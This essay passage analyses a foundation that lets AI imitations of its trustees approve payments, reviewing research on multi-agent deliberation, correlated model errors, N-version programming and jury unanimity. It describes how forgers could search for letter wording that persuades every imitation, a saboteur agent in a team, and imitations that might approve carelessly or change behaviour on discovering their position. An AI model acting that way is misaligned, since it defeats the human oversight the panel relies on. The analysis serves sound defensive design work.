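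In 2017 South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) replayed the deliberation in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, using each of six language models to build 498 agents from the survey records of real respondents. The agents read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. Among the real citizens who took a side, support for resuming was 57 per cent at first, and 59 per cent both after they had studied the materials and after three days of discussion. The agents' initial support ranged from 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the model, but with all six models the debates ended with a majority for halting construction.

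The agents mostly did not persuade one another. When the researchers replaced the debate with a monologue, in which each agent saw only its own earlier turns, the final shares were within 9 percentage points of those after a debate. With Qwen-3.8-flash, support fell from 89 per cent to 43 per cent in debate and to 49 per cent in monologue. The agents were also less likely to change sides when an argument came from a fellow participant than when the same argument had no named source. When the researchers presented the argument as the agent's own earlier statement, between 81 and 93 per cent switched.

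The two studies differ on how much the agents influence each other, perhaps because a puzzle has a solution that one agent can show to another and a reactor policy does not. But in both, the agents often abandoned the position of the person they stood for. Only 35 per cent of Shao's agents in chat mode, and 17 per cent in reasoning mode, kept their person's answer throughout. Imitations built from a long record of decisions may keep their person's position more often than these agents, which were given only one answer or five facts about a person.

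How much disagreement survives also depends on the wording of the prompt. In separate debates on other policy questions, Jang and colleagues found that about half of the agents changed sides, but far fewer did if a single line restated their starting position. Shao found that telling agents to stay in their role reduced full agreement in chat mode from 99 to 82 per cent, while reminding them of their starting belief at every turn brought no further reduction. When tested on a classroom discussion among only 20 people about the ethics of hiring by AI, Shao's agents were more stubborn than the humans. If Carla's imitation still objects after a discussion, the reason may therefore be the prompt rather than Carla's own views.

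A trustee cannot tell from the transcript whether a real exchange took place. Jang and colleagues had two other models score the policy debates for justification, respect and similar qualities. Debates in which no agent changed its mind scored at least as well on nearly every measure as debates in which many did.

### What happens to the one who is right

Above all, discussion should preserve a lone correct objection, such as the one from Carla's imitation about the bank details. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, using teams of four models that talked for four rounds and then voted. In one task, the team ranked 15 objects by their usefulness after a fire on a yacht, and only one agent had the experts' reasoning. The team's error was 56 per cent larger than that agent's. It was 59 per cent larger even when the researchers told the team which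 agent was the expert.

The transcripts show that this happened because the uninformed agents tended to propose a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own, and the expert often gave way. In two of the three tasks of this kind, teams that compromised more did significantly worse. Larger teams also did worse relative to their expert. In earlier research, most human teams had matched their expert once they knew who it was.

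On five standard tests for language models, the teams scored between 6 and 41 per cent below what they would have scored by always following a member that had the right answer. That standard is demanding, since nobody knows in advance which member is right. The teams beat a simple majority vote on all five tests and came within two points of their best single model on four, so discussion is a reasonable way to get a better answer. But on the hardest test, at least one member was right on 47.5 per cent of the questions and the team on only 28 per cent, so the team failed to adopt an available right answer on about a fifth of the questions.

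The same habit of compromise protects a team from sabotage. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to ruin the result, the team did hardly any worse. A compromise dilutes whatever a lone member contributes, whether it is a valid warning from Carla's imitation or an inflated quote from Ben's. The safety check also needs to treat the two alike, but by sending both to a trustee instead of diluting them. The models in the ranking tasks were old and small, though the teams in the standard tests included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

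Imitations can consult one another and still disagree. In *Beyond a Single Judge*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026) built panels of five simulated users to rate the designs of web pages and apps. Each user first gave a rating alone, based on a file of that user's earlier answers. The users then read one another's reasons, and were told to change their ratings only if a reason touched on something they cared about. Their ratings converged only partly. The final scores correlated with human ratings at 0.92, compared with 0.72 for a single model and 0.79 for an average over five differently worded prompts. Wu and colleagues also kept the individual ratings, which showed that groups of users who ranked the designs' makers alike still differed sharply over how much control a design gave them.

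### Recording judgements before any discussion

The foundation should therefore have each imitation record its answer, with probabilities, before it sees anyone else's, and apply the consensus rule to those records. The imitations can then discuss the request, but discussion should only be able to add a deferral, never remove one. If Carla's imitation mentions the bank details and Ana's then withdraws its approval, the request goes to a trustee. If Carla's imitation objects and later changes its answer to approval, the request still goes to a trustee, because the imitation may only be complying with the others. This means trustees will still get some disputes that discussion would have resolved. For small claims, the foundation may decide to accept the answer reached after discussion and save the two minutes.

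A discussion can also help the trustee who has to decide. Jang and colleagues think simulated debates may be more useful for bringing out arguments than for predicting opinions, although they have not tested that use. A trustee who has already recorded her own view could read the best case on each side before deciding.

Separate records are harder to keep inside a tree. When the imitations compare answers at every step, all three build on the same agreed answers to the smaller parts. They have all read the same summary before they answer the hospice question, so their agreement on it is weaker evidence than it seems. Only separate trees keep the judgements independent throughout, but they suffer most from accumulated copying errors. The foundation could compare answers at every step in ordinary use and rerun perhaps one large decision in fifty as three separate trees. If the reruns often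 reached a different decision, a trustee could trace each difference back to where it began and check whether the imitations had agreed on a mistake.

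## Errors that all the imitations share

Keeping the imitations apart stops them from adopting one another's mistakes, but they can still make the same mistake independently. If they all make it, they don't disagree, so the panel acts without asking a trustee.

### What correlated judges are worth

Suppose n judges each estimate the same quantity, their errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. The average of their estimates then has variance σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of m independent judges has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number, which is how many independent judges the panel is worth:

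m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation, or about 1.5 here.

This formula describes averages, and a panel that requires unanimity can do much worse than its effective number implies. In the earlier example, ten imitations each approve a good request with probability 0.95 and a bad one with probability 0.1. If they err independently, they unanimously pass only one bad request in ten billion. But suppose one bad request in a hundred falls into a shared blind spot, such as forged letters on ministry notepaper, and each imitation approves these requests with probability 0.95. All ten then approve such a request 59.9 per cent of the time, so the panel passes about 0.6 per cent of all bad requests.

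| Imitations, all of which must approve | Bad requests that pass, no blind spot | Bad requests that pass, with blind spot | Good requests that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.96% | 85.7% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.60% | 59.9% |
| 20 | practically none | 0.36% | 35.8% |
| 45 | practically none | 0.10% | 9.9% |

In the blind spot, the imitations treat bad requests exactly like good ones, so each added imitation blocks both at the same rate. Requiring only eight approvals out of ten is slightly worse, because 98.8 per cent of requests in the blind spot then pass.

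In this example, the panel passes more than 20 million times as many bad requests as independent imitations with the same average error rate would, even though the correlation between two imitations' errors on bad requests is only 0.07 and the effective number of the ten is 6. The correlation is an average over all bad requests, while nearly all of the danger comes from one in a hundred of them. A high effective number is therefore a poor reason to trust a panel, though a low one is still a good reason to distrust it.

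### Different companies, similar mistakes

Imitations built on one base model inherit its default answers, so a natural step is to build each on a different company's model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how much the available models differ. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on the Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

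Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time, but the pairs matched 60 per cent of the time on average. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

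Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. In the researchers' regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer on about 60 per cent of the questions both get wrong. Coming from the same company adds 2 percentage points, while both being one standard deviation more accurate than average adds about 13 points. So when the foundation moves to better models, its imitations should make fewer mistakes, but they may all share a larger proportion of those that remain. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong.

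The imitations can also share mistaken refusals. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer ranks applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviews the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20 per cent of applicants, some of them no doubt unsuited to the job, got no interview anywhere. Independent random rankings would leave out 0.3 per cent. The foundation would have no way to notice a good applicant whom all three imitations refuse, because a unanimous refusal doesn't reach a trustee either.

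Models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers had since become known. The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74. At the average of 0.77, three models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. All three models also leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points.

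Spiro compares these correlations with values of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research on human forecasters. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who forecast 50 per cent before every coin toss have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake. Part of the 0.77 must come from events that nobody could have predicted. The human figures also come from different questions. The shared lean towards "yes" is better evidence of a common flaw.

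Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* by using questions with known answers. Copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. With 5, 10, 20 or 40 copies, the measured effective number of independent copies stayed between 1.41 and 1.48, and the market was no more accurate than one copy alone. In separate runs with four families of models, the correlation was 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.40 would be equivalent to 2.2 independent judges.

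Begin and colleagues traced much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a late stage of training that makes a model favour the answers people prefer. They compared the open model Tulu 3 before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one, although the larger one also became much more accurate. An imitation built from a model that has not had this training might keep more of its person's peculiarities, but nobody has shown that it would imitate the person well. The questions came from a collection of popular misconceptions, which probably makes the correlations higher than they would be for invoices.

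### How much agreement is too much?

Two models can fail together just because some questions are hard. Suppose both answer every question correctly in the easy half of a test and 60 per cent in the hard half, and their errors within each half are independent. Each is wrong on 20 per cent of the test, so if their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 4 per cent of the questions. Instead, both are wrong on 8 per cent.

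Jo, Garg and Raghavan (*The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, 2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards with this in mind. They estimated the probability that model j gets question i right as Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ), where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the question is, aᵢ is how much ability matters for it, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. They then measured only the agreement that the formula didn't explain. Most of the excess correlations between models shrank considerably, and some became slightly negative.

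Researchers have to estimate the difficulty of a question from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues used only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost independent, because the formula counted any question they all failed as hard. When they added other companies' models, some of which answered those questions correctly, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also proved that a flexible enough formula can explain away any pattern of agreement. They still concluded that some models in the Hugging Face data were too alike, because the models formed clusters that followed developers and model families more closely than skill in particular subjects. They could not tell whether the same was true for Helm.

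The dispute doesn't affect the foundation's losses, since a forger gets paid whether the imitations share a flaw or the forgery is merely hard to spot, but it does affect the remedy. If certain forgeries are hard for every available model to detect, changing base models won't help, and the foundation needs better information about the applicant.

### Gaps in the records

The imitations may also share a gap in their training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Lee Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies the chance that k models trained on one dataset are all wrong about the same case. It separates errors that come from the data from errors that come from the randomness of training, such as a network's random starting values. (Lee Cohen is not the Michael Cohen of the earlier sections.)

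Suppose one request in a thousand comes from refugee associations, whose papers look odd but are genuine. A record of 1,000 past decisions has a 37 per cent chance of containing no such request. In that case, training ten imitations instead of one doesn't help, because none of them was trained on any evidence about these papers. With 5,000 decisions, the chance of having no such request falls to 0.7 per cent. The paper proves that reducing the chance of a joint error to γ can require multiplying the data by an amount proportional to log(1/γ), whatever learning algorithm is used.

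Training several times does help with errors that come from randomness. Let q be the chance that a single model is wrong about a case. Suppose q is below one half and that, with the random numbers held fixed, training on two separate samples gives the same prediction with probability at least 1 − ρ. Then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible samples, the chance that all k models are wrong is at most (2q + √ρ)ᵏ. If q is 0.05 and ρ is 0.01, this bound is 0.8 per cent for three models and about one in ten million for ten. The bound doesn't cover the other samples, which may be as many as one in ten, and errors caused by a gap in the data would occur in those samples.

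Training the models on separate data works better. If three models are trained on independent sets of records, the probability that all three are wrong is q³, or one in 8,000. Ana, Ben and Carla made their own decisions, but on requests to the same foundation, so their records have the same gaps, such as any kind of fraud that the foundation has never encountered.

### People who make the same mistakes

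Engineers long ago tried the foundation's approach with programs instead of imitations. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and a voter compares the outputs. By the 1980s, the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected when their outputs differed too much. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red if the outputs of two programs differed. Advocates of this design argued that separate teams would make different mistakes.

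Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that argument in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Nine students in Virginia and eighteen in California each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted, and the researchers then ran all 27 on the same million tests.

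Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 that their individual failure rates would imply if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests. The shared faults that the researchers had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a common background at one university does not explain the joint failures.

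Some of the mistakes were natural. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is not quite the same when a computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer allowed for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot that it could also be 180.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why programs written separately should tend to fail on the same inputs. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would get x wrong. The chance that two randomly chosen programmers both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ. Failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally hard.

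The same holds for trustees. Suppose one trustee in a thousand would misjudge an ordinary request, but one request in a hundred is so tricky that half of all trustees would misjudge it. The average error rate is 0.6 per cent, so if errors were independent, two trustees would both be wrong about one time in 28,000. Two trustees picked at random are actually both wrong about one time in 400, even if they have nothing in common except the request, because both tend to err on the same tricky requests.

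Eckhardt and Lee also worked out how many versions a majority vote needs. In one of their examples, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and the designer wants a failure rate below one in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen. Where more than half of all programmers would get an input wrong, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Requiring unanimity avoids this problem because the chance that n people all err on x is θ(x)ⁿ, which falls as n grows, though very slowly when θ(x) is close to 1, as in the blind spot above.

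### The experiment repeated with AI

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's task to five AI coding systems running a total of 23 language models, each writing in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, against an expected 115. Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The task requires the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Programs by different AI systems in different languages often failed on exactly the same tests.

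Voting still helped, because it eliminated nearly all the mistakes that individual programs made on their own, though not the one they shared. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a majority vote of three failed 131 times. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group of three failed 419 times.

The results also suggest that requiring unanimity would have worked better than a majority vote. The figures are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs having made the common mistake. If so, a randomly chosen group of three would contain at least two such programs 31 per cent of the time, and a majority vote would then give the wrong answer. All three would make the mistake only 5 per cent of the time. In the other groups where the majority is wrong, one program disagrees, so a rule that defers on any disagreement would call in a human. A flaw that is common among people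 in general is therefore much less dangerous to the foundation than one that all its trustees have, because a single trustee without the flaw is enough to cause a disagreement.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 smaller programming problems. Majority voting among three or five programs achieved 43 or 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 per cent when one model wrote all the programs. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. The researchers also read the code and found that even programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault.

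### Vetting can make people more alike

Eckhardt and Lee treat programmers as a random draw from some population. Vetting changes the population, and it can raise θ(x) for some requests while lowering it for most. Suppose 30 per cent of adults would accept a forged letter on ministry notepaper. Three adults picked at random would all accept it 2.7 per cent of the time. Now suppose the board appoints only retired civil servants, because they are honest and careful with money, and 80 per cent of them trust ministry notepaper enough to accept the letter. All three would then accept it 51 per cent of the time. The panel may be far worse at catching this forgery even if each trustee is a better choice than a random adult.

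One possible explanation Knight and Leveson give for the many shared faults in software is that testing removes the unusual ones. A compiler or a test catches a slip that only one person makes, but mistakes that come from a common misunderstanding survive because the testers share it. Similarly, a vetting board will notice a candidate's strange attitude to receipts but is unlikely to notice a prejudice that its own members hold. Comparing the imitations then removes more of the individual faults, while the shared ones pass both checks.

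This is an argument by analogy. Nobody vetted Knight and Leveson's students for their character, and none of the experiments above measured how correlated error changes when a board selects people by one standard. The size of the effect is unknown, and selection could even reduce the shared errors caused by a particular fault if the board looks for people who lack it.

### Power, speed and persuasion

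Wei Dai's worry about imitations in extreme circumstances fits the same framework. An extreme circumstance is an input x that none of the trustees has faced, and the risk depends on how large θ(x) is. If great power would corrupt nine people in ten, there is a 73 per cent chance that it would corrupt all three independently chosen trustees, and accurate imitations of them would be corrupted too.

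The experiments on correlated error provide very little evidence that power corrupts everyone in the same way, because the systems they tested, such as models answering multiple-choice questions and programs classifying radar echoes, had no power to abuse. They do show that people and models with no contact can fail on the same hard problems, which makes a common moral failure under new conditions more plausible. The closest evidence is the replayed Korean reactor debate, where agents built on six different models all ended up opposing the majority of the real citizens, but that was a shared drift in opinion rather than corruption.

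It also depends on what the imitations can observe. A frozen imitation that sees one invoice at a time cannot tell how many others it has approved, so it cannot become arrogant about its influence or tired of the work. Speed affects it only by changing the requests it receives. A foundation that pays within a second, thousands of times an hour, is a more attractive target for fraud than one run by three people reading letters, so the requests may become worse than those the trustees saw. An imitation that keeps a memory, learns from its own decisions or plans large grants in a tree of consultations is much more likely to discover its position and change its behaviour.

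Persuasion is the most immediate of these dangers, because all three imitations read the same letter. A writer who finds words that work on their common base model has probably persuaded the whole panel. The writer can also search for such words, so it is not reassuring that the blind spot described above covers only 1 per cent of bad requests. If one in a hundred versions of a fraudulent letter falls in the blind spot, a forger who sends 100 different versions has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one that does. With the ten-member panel, a letter in the blind spot succeeds about six times in ten, and the forger can then send it again under other names.

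Deferring to the living trustees doesn't fully solve the problem either. If the letter would persuade them too, they will approve the same payment when a dispute reaches them.

### When the voting rule changes the votes

A consensus rule can make judges agree if they know about it. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) analyses a jury that must be unanimous to convict. Suppose there are ten jurors, guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and each juror's private impression is right 80 per cent of the time. One juror's impression is that the defendant is innocent. Her vote changes the verdict only if the other nine all vote guilty. If they vote by their own impressions, nine impressions of guilt against her one of innocence make the odds of guilt 4⁸, or about 65,000 to one. She should therefore vote guilty, since her vote matters only in that case.

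But the other jurors can reason in the same way, so their guilty votes contain less information than she assumed. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that unanimity can then lead to many errors of both kinds, and that the chance of convicting an innocent person may increase with jury size. In their model, any rule requiring a fixed share of votes short of unanimity becomes reliable as the jury grows.

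Some real people reason like this. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* put groups of three and six people in a comparable position. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their private information pointed to innocence. The theory predicted individual votes fairly well, but the group decisions did not fully match its predictions.

The foundation's imitations should avoid this problem as long as they copy decisions each trustee made alone, since a trustee deciding alone has no reason to think about when her vote will matter. The problem returns if the records come from board meetings where every trustee had to approve, because those votes may already be strategic. It could also return if the developers tell the imitations in the prompt that the others must agree, or train them for reward based on what the panel does. The adjustment Bostrom and colleagues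 propose for members with a veto uses the same reasoning as the juror's, and it is safe only when the others' votes are informative.

Deferral reduces the incentive to approve strategically. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jury model, a single vote to acquit frees the defendant. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, by Coughlan, adds communication between jurors and possible mistrials. A dispute on the foundation's panel is closer to a mistrial than to an acquittal, because a trustee then decides. An imitation of Carla that knew the rules would therefore lose little by recording its doubts. But it might have an incentive to approve carelessly, assuming that another imitation will object if anything is wrong.

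### When unanimity is a warning

If honest judges would sometimes disagree, perfect agreement may mean that something has influenced them all. *When Consensus Acquits* makes this argument about courts. If someone may have captured the whole court, a unanimous conviction could be the result of that capture, while a single dissent is evidence that the court is still free. The paper's example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, whose rule was to acquit when all the judges voted to convict. The usual theory, which goes back to Condorcet in 1785, instead treats judges as independent, so each further vote to convict makes guilt more likely.

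The more imitations there are, the more likely it is that unanimous approval means something in the request has influenced them all. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a request contains something that makes every imitation approve, and that otherwise each imitation approves it independently with probability 0.8. If all three of three imitations approve, the chance that they have been influenced is 1.9 per cent. It rises to 8.6 per cent after ten out of ten approvals and 89 per cent after thirty out of thirty.

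One unanimous approval from a panel of three is hardly suspicious, and on a routine invoice it is expected. The foundation can learn more from a run of decisions. If the living trustees split on one grant application in ten, their imitations should agree on fifty in a row only about once in 200 times. A long run without disputes could mean that the imitations have all reverted to the behavior of their base model, or that applicants have found wording that always wins approval. In either case, it is worth having a trustee review some of those applications.

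This requires a record of how often the trustees disagree on each kind of request. An overall rate could hide the problem, because the trustees might still disagree about travel claims as often as usual after they had stopped disagreeing about building grants. Refusing every unanimous approval, as the Sanhedrin might have done, would make no sense for a panel that handles mostly ordinary requests.

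### Making the errors less alike

Using different base models can make the imitations less likely to share errors that come from a particular company's training. In the betting experiment by Begin and colleagues, this lowered the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40, but at that level ten judges are still equivalent to only about two independent ones. It does nothing about flaws that the trustees share, and little about misconceptions that are common in the public text from which all the companies' models learn. The foundation should choose models by testing which ones fail on different requests, since the company's name is a poor guide to this. It should also check that each model can imitate its trustee well, because a weak imitation dissents often and for no good reason.

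Begin and colleagues also gave copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, which lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a measurable loss of accuracy. But telling Ana's imitation to be a sceptic makes it less like Ana. The foundation could instead add a separate sceptic that imitates nobody and whose only power is to send requests to a trustee. Raising the randomness of the answers also lowered the correlation, but random dissent is as likely to block a good request as a bad one.

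Choosing dissimilar people is the main protection against flaws in the trustees themselves, but ordinary variety may not be enough. Knight and Leveson's students differed widely in education and experience, yet the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of the faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers don't leave this to chance, but work out which failures could affect all the parts at once and change the design to prevent them. The foundation could do the same by listing the frauds it fears most and appointing at least one person who is unlikely to fall for each, such as a former bank investigator who wouldn't trust a letter because of its notepaper. It could also let different boards choose trustees, so that no single board's prejudices decide all the appointments.

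One such person protects the panel only if her imitation keeps the relevant habit, but imitations tend to lose a person's unusual traits. The foundation should test the investigator's imitation on forged letters before relying on it.

Giving the imitations separate information can reduce errors caused by gaps in the training records and by persuasion, which neither different models nor different people fully remove. The foundation could train Carla's imitation partly on decisions she made for another charity, so that its training records have different gaps. It could also show the imitations different evidence about each request. If one of them sees only the bank details and the public register of charities, the applicant's letter cannot persuade it. A forger would then have to falsify the register as well. But Carla has never decided requests without reading the letter, so she would have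 to make a few hundred decisions that way to provide training data. Her imitation would also dissent more often, simply because it knows less.

Planted test cases reveal the errors that the imitations share, though they do not make the errors less alike. The foundation mixes known bad requests into the ordinary stream, blocks any payment on them, and counts how many all three imitations approve. This measures how often all three err together, without assuming that their errors are independent. If the panel approves none of 300 planted requests, the foundation can be about 95 per cent confident that the panel approves fewer than 1 per cent of requests of that kind.

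Much lower rates are impractical to establish this way, because showing that the panel passes fewer than one in a million bad requests would require the foundation to plant about three million of them. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by Butler and Finelli, concludes that testing cannot establish such low failure rates for software on which lives depend, or show that separately written programs fail independently at those rates. Extremely small probabilities of joint error, like the one in ten billion for ten independent imitations, therefore rest on an assumption of independence that nobody can check.

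The tests also cover only the tricks that their writers thought of. If the trustees write them, the tests will miss whatever all the trustees overlook, so the foundation should pay outsiders to write them, preferably people who have investigated or committed fraud. When a planted request gets through, retraining the imitations on it may fix that example but not the general weakness. The foundation needs fresh tests of the same kind to find out, and it has to keep commissioning new kinds of test for as long as forgers keep inventing new tricks.
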